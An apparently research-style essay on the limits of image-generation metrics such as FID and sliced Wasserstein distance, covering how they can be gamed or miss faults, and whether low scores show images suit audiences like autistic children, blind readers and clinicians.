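The choice of reference set should start from the claim the score has to support. For a claim about watercolour foxes, the set should contain watercolours of foxes by several painters, as varied in pose and palette as the generator's output should be. Whether those paintings suit the intended viewers is a separate question. Lee and Pak recommend concentrated sets such as FFHQ because FID tracked ImageReward better on them. Their advice is useful for choosing between two suitable collections, but a score on FFHQ's faces is weak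 evidence of how well a model generates landscapes.

The reference images should also be absent from the generator's training data. *ImageReward* (2023) warns that some models may have trained on COCO images, which would give them an unfair advantage.

A second real collection can supply a baseline besides the real-real one. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) adds disease to healthy scans, and also reports the FID between healthy scans and real diseased ones. The paper counts it as success if the edited scans are as far from the healthy ones as real diseased scans are. But two sets can be equally far from a third without being close to each other, so the edited scans should also be compared directly with the real diseased ones.

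A reference set needs more description than the name of its dataset. *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (2024) uses two reference sets from COCO, one of 40,504 photographs at 256 pixels and one of 10,000 at 512 pixels that match the prompts. Lee and Pak's FFHQ has 70,000 images, while the FFHQ statistics in *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) come from 60,000. That paper sets a good example by listing the reference statistics behind every FID. For a custom collection, readers also need to know where the images came from, who selected them and by what rule, and how many belong to each style or subject.

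## Image sets that score well and are wrong

Even with a carefully chosen reference set, images that are nothing like it can get a low FID, because very different sets of feature vectors can have the same mean and covariance.

### Different distributions with an FID of zero

Vashist and colleagues give a simple case. In the reference set, the features are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1). In the generated set, each feature is instead spread evenly between −√3 and √3. An even spread between −a and a has variance a²/3, which here is 1. The two sets therefore have the same mean and covariance, so their Fréchet distance is zero, but about 8% of the Gaussian values lie beyond ±√3, where the generated set has none.

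Hao Chen proves that for every distribution of features with any variation, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance. If the features aren't Gaussian, the Gaussian with their mean and covariance is an example. If they are Gaussian, we can replace each independent component with one that is equally likely to be one standard deviation above or below its mean.

Adding images doesn't help FID distinguish distributions with the same mean and covariance. Chen built a two-clump distribution that matches real CIFAR-10 features in both. With 2,000 points per set, its FID was 24.5, compared with 24.3 for real images, and with 25,000 the scores were 2.00 and 1.99. KID has a similar limitation, because its cubic similarity function can't distinguish distributions whose moments match up to third order.

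### Random projections in high dimensions

In principle, SWD can distinguish the Gaussian set from the even one, because it is zero only when two distributions are equal. Along any single feature, sorting each set's values and pairing them in order gives a squared distance of about 0.046. Over 2,048 independent features, these squared distances add up to a true squared Wasserstein distance of about 93, while the Fréchet formula gives 0.

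But each random projection mixes all the features, and a weighted sum of many independent values is nearly Gaussian even when the values are not. *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1984) showed that, under suitable conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives quantitative versions of the result.

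In our example, both projected sets are then almost Gaussian with the same mean and variance. Their average squared distance is about 0.00000003, by a standard approximation from fourth moments. Two sets of 5,000 images from the same source differ by at least 0.0004 on average, more than 10,000 times as much, so nobody could detect the difference between the projected sets in practice.

*Fast Approximation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Concentration of Random Projections* (2021) uses the same effect to estimate SWD with less computation for high-dimensional data. Where that approximation is accurate, SWD measures little more than means and spreads, much like FID. But the approximation is guaranteed to be accurate only when the features depend weakly on each other. Inception features are correlated, so their projections may keep more of their shape.

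Chen's tests on real features suggest that slicing helps somewhat. The tests used 200 CIFAR-10 images per set, 128 numbers per image and eight kinds of departure from the real data, four of which left the mean and covariance unchanged. MIND ranked a mild and a severe version of each departure in the correct order 84% of the time on average, compared with 66% for FID. On its worst kind of departure, MIND was correct 51% of the time, no better than guessing.

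### Noise that outscores photographs

Actual pixels can also produce matched moments. Chen started with 512 images of random noise, each 64 pixels wide, and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to bring the mean and covariance of their Inception features closer to those of an ImageNet reference set. The finished images were still unrecognisable, but they had a better FID (24.7) than 512 held-out photographs (58.6). On CIFAR-10, the adjusted noise scored 31.1 and the photographs scored 76.0. KID was practically zero for both the ImageNet photographs and the adjusted noise.

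The experiment shows that a set of images can get a low FID without containing a single recognisable picture. It doesn't show that noise is closer to ImageNet than photographs are, because the photographs' score of 58.6 is mostly finite-sample bias. The noise avoided much of this bias because Chen optimised it against the same sample that later served as the reference, which fitted it to the particular photographs in that sample. The noise would probably lose its lead against a fresh sample of ImageNet.

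Berthet and colleagues carried out a similar attack with 4,096 copies of one picture. If the reference features have mean μ, and their covariance matrix has perpendicular directions uᵢ with variances λᵢ, the attack aims for the points

$$v_i^{\pm}=\mu\pm\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}\,u_i,\qquad\text{each with weight }\frac{\lambda_i}{2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean 0 and variances 4 and 1. A set with only four distinct points can match these statistics if each point lies √5 from the centre, where 5 is the total variance. Two points lie on the first axis with weight 0.4 each, and two lie on the second with weight 0.1 each. The variances are then 0.8 × 5 = 4 and 0.2 × 5 = 1.

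The attack adjusted each copy of the picture to bring its features near one of these targets, with changes too small to see, so the set still looked like one picture repeated 4,096 times. FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value and MIND to 31.1%. MIND is more robust, as its paper reports, but it still fell by more than two thirds. An attack aimed at MIND's sorted projections might lower it further.

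### Fréchet hacking

Training a generator on the Fréchet distance, as FD-loss does, can unintentionally exploit the same weakness that lets noise images score well. *AdvFD* calls this *Fréchet hacking*. The score used for training keeps improving while the images, or their scores on other features, stagnate or get worse.

The paper first demonstrates the weakness on a generator with frozen weights. The same noise pattern is added to every generated image and optimized only to lower FID. FID falls from 3.31 to 2.56, even though the pattern is plainly visible. The paper then follows the generator JiT-B as it trains on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Fréchet distance on those features falls by 29.4%, while its distance on CLIP features rises by 8.5%.

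Training on several extractors reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The table compares generators before and after FD-loss training on SigLIP, Inception and MAE features. Each number is an average FDr, and real validation photographs score 1. The held-out extractors are ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. The averages for the training extractors were calculated from other averages in the paper.

| Generator | Three training extractors | Three held-out extractors |
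|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 16.2 → 2.6 | 15.1 → 8.5 |
| JiT-L | 11.2 → 1.0 | 10.3 → 5.5 |
| JiT-H | 6.3 → 0.9 | 9.1 → 4.4 |
| pMF-B | 15.6 → 2.5 | 11.8 → 4.5 |
| pMF-H | 7.7 → 1.1 | 6.1 → 2.7 |

The held-out scores also improved, though much less, so the training did more than exploit the extractors it targeted. On those extractors, JiT-H's images ended up closer to the training photographs than real validation photographs are. On the held-out extractors, they were still more than four times as far away as the validation photographs.

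The paper's remedy is to add an extractor that is trained alongside the generator. Training alternates between adjusting this extractor to increase the Fréchet distance and adjusting the generator to reduce it. The features are rescaled by the mean and covariance of the real ones, because otherwise the extractor could raise the distance just by scaling up its features. Adding the extractor lowered JiT-B's held-out average from 8.5 to 6.0. It is trained to expose errors that the fixed extractors miss, but the training still compares only means and covariances.

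Another remedy in the same paper adds guidance from a learned critic. It lowered the held-out average to 6.8 but raised FID from 1.00 to 1.77, so anyone choosing by FID would have rejected it.

### Copied training images

A generator can also get a good score by reproducing its training photographs, especially since those photographs often serve as the reference set too. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) points out that FID gives a very good score to a model that only memorizes a small sample. Using real ImageNet photographs, Vashist and colleagues measured an FID of 0.76 for a set of 50,000 different images, and still only 3.47 for a set of 10,000 different images, each repeated five times.

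*Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019) tested generators that had memorized their training data. Comparing their FID against the training images with their FID against unseen test images did not reveal the memorization. The paper detected it by searching for the generator input that best reproduces a given photograph, then comparing the errors for training and test photographs.

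Copying can go unnoticed in published work. CIFAR-10 contains several near-identical versions of certain car photographs. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) identifies these duplicates and reports finding the same cars, by chance, among the sample images in two other papers, whose models had impressive FIDs.

FID can still rise when copying reduces variety. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) tracked a diffusion model as it trained on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. FID fell until the model began to reproduce training images, then gradually rose. The rise would be a useful warning during training, but someone who saw only the final score couldn't tell copying from any other fault.

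Detecting copies requires comparing individual images. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) measures the distances d₁ and d₂ from a generated image to its nearest and second-nearest training images, and counts the image as memorized if d₁/d₂ is below 1/3. An image with distances of 2 and 9 counts as a copy because its ratio is 0.22, while one with distances of 8 and 9 has a ratio of 0.89 and does not. This test would miss the CIFAR-10 cars, because a copied car is close to two or more training images, so its ratio could be near 1.

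The number of images checked for copying also matters. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) chose its models by both FID and a copy-detection score, because memorization can make FID deceptively low. It checked 50 random images per model and setting. If 1% of a model's images were copies, a sample of 50 would contain none about 60% of the time.

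*Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* (2026) checks for copying across the whole set by comparing how close the generated images are to training images and to unseen test images. If they are consistently closer to the training images, the generator is probably copying. The paper warns that this check can miss rare copies, so it also searches for near-identical pixels and finds no duplicates.

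### Missing kinds of image

FID is quite good at detecting missing classes. Vashist and colleagues measured an FID of 0.76 for a set of real ImageNet photographs covering 1,000 classes. It rose to 7.80 when they restricted the set to 500 classes, 17.66 with 250 and 35.46 with 100. In Chen's tests with 200 images per set, FID detected the loss of two of CIFAR-10's ten classes in 93% of trials, and MIND did in 83%.

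FID is much worse at detecting a general loss of variety, in which every image moves slightly towards the average. When Chen shrank all deviations from the mean by 5%, FID detected the change in only 8% of trials, hardly more than the 5% expected by chance. With 2,500 images per set, a 10% shrinkage lowered FID from 19.50 to 19.43, because the less varied set had a smaller sampling bias, and this outweighed the penalty for the missing variety.

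### Realism and variety in one number

FID stays the same if we swap the generated set and the reference set. A generator that makes only cats, scored against cats and dogs, therefore gets the same FID as one that makes cats and dogs, scored against cats alone. The first has too little variety and the second makes pictures that don't belong, but we can't tell these faults apart from FID alone.

In Chen's results for the diffusion model DiT-XL/2, one ImageNet class had an FID of 121.0 at a guidance scale of 1 and 121.3 at a scale of 8. At a scale of 1, 41% of the generated images counted as realistic and the set covered 73% of the real photographs. At a scale of 8, 77% counted as realistic, but the set covered only 11% of the photographs. Both FIDs contain a lot of bias because each set had 500 images, but the two sets clearly fail in different ways.

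Vashist and colleagues compare BigGAN, a generator from 2018, with the one-step version of IMM, a generator from 2025. BigGAN has the better FID (6.67 against 8.11), though IMM's pictures look more varied in the samples the paper prints. Preferring BigGAN could be reasonable if its pictures were more realistic, but FID alone can't show whether they are.

### Precision and recall

The percentages for DiT-XL/2 are precision and recall, the most common way to separate realism from variety. For each real image, the method draws a ball in feature space that reaches to its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball built the same way around the generated images.

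Vashist and colleagues show that the balls can cover too much. In their example, five real images are at the corners of a regular pentagon, each 1 unit from the centre. One generated image is at the centre, and five more are at the corners of a larger pentagon, which is rotated by 36 degrees and has its corners 1.12 units from the centre. No generated image coincides with a real one.

With k = 1, the ball around each real point has a radius of 1.18. The generated point at the centre is 1 unit from every real point, and each outer generated point is 0.66 from the nearest real point. All six generated points therefore fall inside these balls, so precision is 100%. The balls around the outer generated points have a radius of 1.12 and cover all the real points, so recall is also 100%. The two sets have the same mean and sample covariance, so their Fréchet distance is zero.

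The same paper also finds problems with real images, which are stronger evidence than its example of eleven points. Increasing k from 1 to 10 raised one generator's precision from 0.52 to 0.95 without any change to its images. When 100 ImageNet classes grew from 10% of a set to 90%, recall rose slightly, from 0.711 to 0.740, while FID rose from 0.76 to 26.64.

In another of the paper's tests, adding noise to an encoded version of 5,000 photographs visibly damaged them, but precision and recall both stayed at 1.00. This test is somewhat unfair because the reference set contained the undamaged original of every damaged picture. A damaged picture counts as realistic if it stays within the ball around its own original, and a new image from a generator wouldn't have an original in the reference set.

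### Chamfer distance

Vashist and colleagues propose dropping the balls and averaging the distances themselves. For sets P and Q and a feature extractor f, the one-sided *Chamfer distance* is

$$d(P,Q)=\frac1{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\min_{y\in Q}\|f(x)-f(y)\|.$$

Chamfer-Fidelity measures the distance from each generated image to its nearest real one, and Chamfer-Coverage measures the distance from each real image to its nearest generated one. Lower is better for both. The pentagons score 0.72 on Chamfer-Fidelity and 0.66 on Chamfer-Coverage, so the difference that precision and recall did not detect is obvious.

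The paper scored 100,000 images from each of several ImageNet generators. The Chamfer distances in the table are computed from DINOv2 features and multiplied by 100.

| Generator | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 6.67 | 743 | 81.8 | 70.7 |
| IMM, 1 step | 8.11 | 384 | 80.5 | 60.0 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 318 | 76.2 | 62.6 |
| DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | 1.92 | 109 | 58.0 | 53.9 |
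| Drifting-L | 1.24 | 213 | 69.0 | 57.1 |
| iMF-XL/2 | 1.48 | 139 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| IMM, 8 steps | 1.69 | 129 | 63.6 | 54.9 |
| JiT-H/16 | 1.65 | 80 | 56.6 | 52.7 |
| Priming-L | 0.93 | 88 | 60.7 | 54.1 |

BigGAN and one-step IMM are close in fidelity but far apart in coverage, which fits the impression that IMM's pictures are more varied. StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 have similar FIDs, but DiT-XL/2 does better on both Chamfer distances. JiT-H/16 also does better on both than eight-step IMM, despite a similar FID. Drifting-L has a lower FID than iMF-XL/2 but does worse on both Chamfer distances.

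Vashist and colleagues conclude that small differences in FID are no longer reliable evidence of progress. The table supports this, but it is weaker evidence for the Chamfer formula itself. In all four pairs, the generator with the better Chamfer distances also has the better Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features (FD-DINOv2), so the change of features could explain most of the disagreement with FID. Priming-L and DiT-XL/2 are a better test of the formula because Priming-L has the better FD-DINOv2 while DiT-XL/2 is better on both Chamfer distances, though the difference in coverage is only 0.2. Nobody rated these images, so the table doesn't show which ranking is right.

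The same benchmark supports the warning about Fréchet hacking. Training JiT-H on Inception features lowered its FID from 1.65 to 0.39 but worsened its Chamfer-Fidelity from 56.6 to 61.7 and its Chamfer-Coverage from 52.7 to 54.5. The training also cut the number of generation steps from 99 to 1, which could account for some of the worsening.

Chamfer-Fidelity, like any comparison with the nearest photograph, gives a perfect score to a generator that only copies. Chamfer-Coverage is insensitive to proportions, because one nearby generated image is enough to cover a real one. When the share of 100 ImageNet classes rose from 10% to 30%, Chamfer-Coverage barely changed, from 10.09 to 10.14, while FID rose from 0.76 to 2.73.

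Generated images can also lie closer to the reference photographs than a fresh sample of real photographs does, so a short distance to the nearest photograph isn't quite the same as realism. On Inception features with 10,000 images per set, the one-step generator iMF-XL/2 had a Chamfer-Fidelity of 10.50 and real photographs had 10.59, where lower is closer. This can happen when a generator keeps to typical pictures, because a fresh sample of photographs includes unusual ones.

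### ZID

Chen's ZID instead compares how similar the images within each set are to one another. If the generated images resemble each other more than the real ones do, the set has too little variety. If they resemble each other less, the set is too spread out, often because some images are unrealistic. ZID measures similarity in three ways, combines the results into one score, and uses the permutation test to check whether chance could explain it. When the three measures agree, ZID also reports whether the set has too little variety or is too spread out.

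For DiT-XL/2, ZID correctly distinguished too much spread, at a guidance scale of 1, from too little, at 4 and 8, in all six classes tested. It also detected the 5% shrinkage in 97% of trials, while FID detected it in 8%. The ZID score was 17.2 for the optimised noise and 0.86 for real photographs, and none of 499 random splits scored as high as the noise. Chen doesn't treat that last result as a proper p-value, because the noise was fitted to the reference set.

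ZID detected the two missing CIFAR-10 classes in 85% of trials, less often than FID. For a CIFAR-10 diffusion model run with 15 or 25 steps, its similarity measures gave conflicting directions, so it reported none. The permutation test rejected every pretrained generator that Chen compared with real images. Those rejections are probably correct, since none of the generators is perfect, but a p-value can't show whether a difference is large enough to matter. The ZID score can rank generators, but only when the set sizes, features, reference set and image preparation are the same.

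Copying is also a problem for ZID. If a generator reproduced its training photographs without repeats, and the reference set contained other photographs from the same source, ZID should show no difference between the generated and reference sets.

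## Whether a low score shows that images suit their audience

FID, SWD and their newer alternatives compare images with other images, and no viewer takes part. Yet people often want a score to tell them something about viewers, such as whether a set of illustrations is ready for a classroom, or whether synthetic scans are safe for training a diagnostic tool. Getting from a low score to that conclusion takes four premises:

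1. The reference set suits the audience.
2. The metric registers what that audience needs from the images.
3. A score for the whole set holds for the individual images in it.
4. The score is a sound estimate, with enough images and matching preparation.

Suppose a developer offers a picture generator to a school for autistic children, and the generator has a low FID against 5,000 published children's illustrations. To rely on that score, the school has to believe that the published illustrations suit its pupils, that Inception features change when a picture would confuse or upset a pupil, that very few individual pictures are unsuitable, and that the developer computed FID properly. If these four claims were independent and the school were 80% sure of each, it would be only 41% sure that all four were true.

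A developer can get a reliable estimate by using enough images and preparing both sets in the same way, and we will assume this developer has done both. The other premises depend on facts about the audience, which careful computation cannot provide.

### Reference images and the people who see them

Social Stories are short illustrated texts that prepare autistic children for everyday situations, such as a haircut or a first day at school. *AI-Assisted Social Story Intervention for Special Education* (Enkhjargal, Lalwani and Salam, 2026) describes AdaptED Stories, a program that drafts their text and pictures. Seven special-education practitioners in the United Arab Emirates tried it. They liked being able to make the child the main character, but they found some pictures too Western. One said a school scene looked American, and wanted the other pupils to look more Arab and the building to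 reflect local architecture. Others asked for local clothing, such as the abaya and the kandora.

These details affect whether children can understand the pictures. The practitioners explained that autistic children often use familiar objects and clothes to make sense of a picture. One practitioner had made stories that showed the parents in particular clothing because that was how the student understood things.

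Enkhjargal and colleagues computed neither FID nor SWD, so their study shows a need but doesn't test either metric. Still, a score could mislead here. If the reference set showed American classrooms, a generator that drew Emirati children in an Emirati school would probably score worse than one that drew American classrooms.

A reference set of Emirati classrooms would help, but a low score against it still wouldn't show that the images suit their audience. One practitioner pointed out that one happy child might clap while another might only smile slightly. Another practitioner said that some students respond better to photographs than to cartoons. The audience for a personalised story is one child, and nobody has thousands of pictures already known to suit that child.

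The difficulty with a larger audience is that people disagree. For *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) collected more than 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The images showed six kinds of everyday object, such as cars, cooking pots and storefronts. Some were real photographs from the three regions and others came from two commercial generators. Each image or comparison had one judge from each region.

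People in different places often disagreed about whether an exaggerated, stereotyped picture of a region was representative of it. They also disagreed about which pictures were appealing. The qualities they preferred included realism, but also bold colours, luxurious objects and exaggerated backgrounds. Such backgrounds were rare in the real photographs.

Pictures that some residents prefer could score poorly on FID against a collection of residents' own photographs, even though that collection seems like the fairest reference set. If the reference images were instead chosen for their appeal, stereotyped pictures could score well. The right reference set depends on whether the pictures should inform people or please them, and someone has to choose it before computing a score.

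Hall and colleagues discuss FID but tested other metrics, including precision and coverage, which also need a reference set. In their study, people judged which of two images showed an object more like the one in a third image. Distances between CLIP or DINOv2 features agreed with these judgments better than distances between Inception-v3 features did.

### Blind readers

Even with a well-chosen reference set, a low score doesn't show that images suit their audience if the metric can't measure what that audience needs. In an extreme case, Chen's optimised noise scored better than photographs, but ordinary images can also fail in less obvious ways.

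Tactile graphics are raised pictures that blind people read with their fingers. *Text-based Tactile Graphics Generation for the Visually Impaired* (Gao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers have optimised image generators for realism on a screen rather than for reading by touch. In *A Comparative Evaluation of GenAI-Assisted Tactile Graphics* (Tanaka, Tsutsui and Ochiai, 2025), totally blind people who supervise tactile graphics professionally judged some generated ones. According to Fasolino's summary in *Tact* (2026), they rated some as highly as conventional graphics, but others had lines that were too thin or parts that overlapped.

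These judgments show what touch requires and did not test FID or SWD, but we can infer that neither metric could check the thickness of a line. Lines and gaps must be a certain number of millimetres wide to be read by touch, and an image file contains only pixels. In Fasolino's own system, which prints stories in braille with a raised picture, strokes must be at least 2.5 mm wide and gaps at least 3 mm. A picture that just meets these limits would fail both if printed at half the size, but its FID and patch SWD would not change because the file is the same.

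Fixing the print size would remove that problem. If every generated picture then had lines half as thick as those in a reference set of good tactile graphics, both metrics would probably rise. Overlapping parts are harder for the metrics to detect. A dog's tail that crosses its back leg could confuse a blind reader, but it changes only a few of the patches that Sliced Wasserstein Distance compares, and the network used for Fréchet Inception Distance was trained on photographs, many of which show dogs with a tail in front of a leg.

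### Clinicians

Medical imaging offers more direct evidence, because researchers computed the scores. In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) altered real brain scans in known ways and recorded how FID, an approximate sliced Wasserstein distance on image features, and other metrics changed.

They compared these metrics with a practical test. One network tried to outline the tumours or blood vessels in each scan, and a second estimated how well the outline would overlap with a correct one. An estimate of 1 means perfect overlap. The table shows the strongest version of each change.

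| Scans | Change | Estimated overlap | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | None | 0.948 | Baseline |
| Tumours | Blurred tumour edges | 0.845 | Almost unchanged |
| Tumours | Altered brightness inside the tumour | 0.881 | Almost unchanged |
| Vessels | None | 0.907 | Baseline |
| Vessels | Rician noise, typical of MRI scanners | 0.451 | Much worse |
| Vessels | Copies of training scans replace 45% of the set | 0.909 | Better |
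| Vessels | Rarest anatomy missing | 0.904 | Better |

The blurred edges matter most for patients, because surgeons and radiotherapists use edges to plan treatment. The estimated overlap fell by about a tenth, while the paper describes the changes in FID, the sliced distance and nearly all the other metrics as negligible. Its chart can't show how small those changes were, because it rescales 19 metrics against one another within each test, and one metric that changed more than the rest pushes all the others to nearly the same value.

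The result is still plausible, because blurring the edge of a tumour alters only a thin band of pixels and so probably changes the averaged features only slightly. The sliced distance may have had a further limitation, since Deo and colleagues cite the fast approximation as its source, and that approximation measures little more than means and spreads.

A fifth of the original vessel scans lacked a small artery at the base of the brain. When Deo and colleagues removed those scans, FID and the sliced distance both improved. But the remaining set would be less useful to a hospital, because a diagnostic tool trained on it would have no examples of brains without that artery.

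They also compared complete generators. According to the paper, a GAN had better distances on several metrics than a variational autoencoder, which learns by compressing and reconstructing images. But the GAN's vessels had an estimated overlap of 0.67, against 0.86 for the autoencoder's. The chart for this comparison rescales the metrics within each generator, so readers can't use it to compare distances across generators. The tests on altered scans are therefore stronger evidence.

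*Report on the AAPM Grand Challenge on deep generative modeling* (2024) describes a competition to generate medical images, with 10,000 images from each entry. The organisers ranked nine of the twelve entries by image statistics relevant to medicine. Their overall ranking didn't match FID's. The order of entries also changed with the family of statistics used, so there was no single medical ranking for FID to match.

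*Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation* (Woodland, Castelo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether using an extractor trained on medical images would solve the problem. The study used sixteen StyleGAN2 generators, four for each of four kinds of scan. It computed Fréchet distances with seven extractors trained on ImageNet and four trained on RadImageNet, a database of 1.35 million medical images.

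Extractors trained on medical images matched expert judgment less well than those trained on ImageNet. On chest X-rays, all seven ImageNet extractors ranked the four generators in the same order as the radiologists did. With the RadImageNet version of Inception-v3, the best score went to a generator whose X-rays included several with obviously distorted anatomy, according to a chest radiologist. On liver scans, the medical extractors ranked one generator among the worst, although specialists found its images the most realistic.

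This result counts in favour of ordinary FID, which tracked the experts' ratings better than a specialised version did. But the experts were judging realism, and a realistic scan can still have a fault that matters for treatment. The paper also calls one correlation with their ratings significant at a p-value of 0.064, although its stated threshold was 0.05.

The liver scans also show that specialists can often tell generated images from real ones even when the FID is very low. The FID between the best generator's images and the real scans was only 0.78 times the FID between two random halves of the real scans. Sampling bias probably explains part of this low ratio, because each half contained fewer images than the full set. Specialists accepted only 34% of that generator's images as real, compared with 70% of the real scans.

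### Images that are harmful without looking harmful

Some images are dangerous because of what they lead people to do. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, call this functional visual harm. One example is a cartoon poster in a child-friendly style that gives unsafe advice about medicine. They wrote 669 requests for images of this kind, including false documents and imitation login screens, and sent them to 11 image generators. On average, the generators refused 2.45% of the requests.

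The benchmark includes neither FID nor SWD, so the study again shows only the need to check suitability. Both metrics would probably miss a dangerous error. If the reference set consisted of genuine health posters for children, a dangerous poster could share their layout, colours, lettering and cheerful characters, and differ from a safe one only in the number of tablets it recommends. Changing "1" to "4" would alter only a handful of the patches that SWD compares, and FID relies on Inception-v3, which was trained to recognise objects and not to check doses.

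A better image can even be more dangerous. Zhu and colleagues had three AI models rate the images on scales from 1 to 5, and checked a sample of the ratings against human ratings. GPT Image 2 scored highest on average both for following instructions (4.64) and for fully depicting the harmful content (4.93).

Specialised safety detectors missed most of these images, finding between 1.6% and 44% of 500 harmful ones. A method that separately assessed the content, the harm and how the image supported that harm found 90.8% using GPT-5.4. This suggests that software can check for a need of this kind if someone first specifies what to look for, which FID and SWD provide no way to do.

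### Rare images and the average

One of the AdaptED stories, about a visit to a barber, was supposed to make the barbershop feel safe. Its text describes a busy shop where people are chatting and laughing. The picture shows the child sitting beside the barber with other people in the background, and a therapist who reviewed it noticed that these people could seem to be laughing at the child.

Two therapists rated the pictures for 21 stories on six criteria, each from 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 4.76 to 4.95, with suitability for autistic children at 4.90. That criterion had 42 ratings, so forty-one 5s and one 1 would produce the same average. The therapists described the problem in the barbershop in their written comments, and nobody could have found it from the averages.

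FID is even less sensitive to rare images than an average rating is. Suppose the reference images have variance σ² along one direction in feature space. A generator reproduces their distribution, except that a small share ε of its images is bad. These bad images are shifted by δ standard deviations along that direction but are otherwise distributed like the reference images.

The bad images move the generated mean by εδσ. They also raise the variance from σ² to σ²(1 + ε(1 − ε)δ²), because the gap between the two groups adds to the spread. The Fréchet distance is therefore

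$$\mathrm{FD}=\sigma^2\Big[(\varepsilon\delta)^2+\Big(\sqrt{1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2}-1\Big)^2\Big].$$

If 0.1% of the images lie 10 standard deviations from the mean along one direction, they add only about 0.0025 times the variance along that direction to FID. The shift in the mean contributes 0.0001 and the change in spread about 0.0024.

Unless the variance along the direction were at least about 20, the bad images would raise FID by less than one standard deviation of the noise that Chong and Forsyth measured with 50,000 images.

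The squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distance along the same direction is 0.045, 18 times the Fréchet distance. To calculate it, we sort both sets and pair them by rank. The bad images pair with the highest 0.1% of the reference values, which average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. The bad images average 10, so the gap averages about 6.6. Squaring this gap and multiplying by 0.1% gives about 0.044, and smaller differences account for the rest.

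The advantage grows as the bad images become rarer. All the values in this table are multiples of σ²:

| Share of bad images | Fréchet distance | Squared Wasserstein distance along the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 0.1% | 0.0025 | 0.045 |
| 0.01% | 0.000026 | 0.0037 |

When the bad images become ten times rarer, the Fréchet distance falls by a factor of about 70 to 100, because both of its terms are roughly proportional to the square of the bad images' share of the set. The Wasserstein distance falls by a factor of only 12 to 15.

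SWD lacks this advantage because it averages over random directions, most of which show little of the gap. If 0.1% of the images are bad and the 2,048 features are independent with equal variance, the squared distance averages about 0.00000005 times the variance. Chance alone produces a squared distance at least 8,000 times as large between two sets of 5,000 images. Correlated features would change these numbers, but the bad images would have to lie along one of the dominant directions to have much effect.

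Yet the bad images in this example are easy to find individually, because the extractor's features capture the fault that averaging over the set hides. An ordinary image would practically never lie 10 standard deviations from the mean, so if a program sorted the 50,000 images along that direction, the 50 bad ones would all be at the top.

The example also overstates how sensitive the metrics are to such an image. A laughing figure in the background of a barbershop probably differs from an ordinary barbershop scene by far less than 10 standard deviations in every direction that Inception-v3 learned.

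Even if only 0.1% of generated pictures are bad, viewers may not find them rare. A child who looked at 200 independently generated pictures would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one bad one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the pictures show. A few ugly landscapes would do no harm, but a few posters that give the wrong dose of a medicine might.

### What the scores can still do

Someone could fairly object that FID and SWD aren't faulty for failing to measure whether a picture suits its audience, since their designers never set out to measure that. Heusel and colleagues wanted a way to follow a generator's training and compare it with other generators, and Karras and colleagues wanted to detect losses of variety.

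A low score doesn't seem to show that images suit their audience, but the metrics still have uses. One is the *regression check*, in which developers compute the same score before and after changing their software to see whether the change broke something. Suppose the intended viewers have already approved a generator, and its developers then replace the code that saves the images. They can generate a new set from the same prompts and compare it with the approved output. If the FID between the two sets is well above the FID between two batches of approved output, something has probably gone wrong, and somebody should look at the pictures.

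This works because viewers have already approved the earlier output, so the metric only has to detect whether the output has changed. The damage tests show that FID detects large changes in most cases. A low score still does not rule out a new fault that affects one image in a thousand.

An organisation choosing among many generators can also use the metrics as a first filter, provided the audience has vetted the reference set. For example, therapists might go through 3,000 illustrations and remove any that could upset or confuse their pupils. The developers could then score each generator against the remaining pictures and drop the generators that score far worse than the others. FID's agreement with the radiologists' ranking on chest X-rays suggests that such a filter can work.

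A distance score should be used only as a lenient filter, because a high score doesn't prove that images are unsuitable. In the study by Deo and colleagues, nearly all the metrics showed a large difference between real scans and those from every generator. But the diffusion model's vessels had an estimated overlap of 0.91, about the same as the 0.907 for real scans. A strict cut-off on distance could have ruled out a generator whose images worked well for that task.

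A filter also stops being useful if developers train against it, as the results on Fréchet hacking show, so the organisation would do better to keep its vetted set private. The next step is to test images from the passing generators with the people who will use them.

### Task performance

The most direct test is whether people can use the images for their intended purpose. Fasolino describes a study by Theurel and colleagues in which 23 children blind from an early age tried to identify tactile pictures of eight common objects. On average, they recognised 31% of the pictures. They recognised 36% of the textured pictures, 30% of those moulded in plastic and 27% of those with raised outlines.

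A developer of tactile graphics could run the same test on generated pictures, but should include good existing graphics of the same objects for comparison, much as FID needs a real-real baseline. Blind readers recognised 31% of the pictures made by conventional methods, so without this comparison, a similar result for generated pictures could be mistaken for failure.

A program can test images in place of people if a program will be using them, as when synthetic scans train a segmentation tool. But the test only shows how well the images suit that task. In the study by Deo and colleagues, the estimated overlap hardly changed when the rarest anatomy disappeared or when copies replaced nearly half the set. It also stayed the same when the researchers gave brain tissue a physically implausible contrast. FID did change with the altered contrast, which is a reason to compute it alongside a task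 test.

### Ratings by the intended viewers

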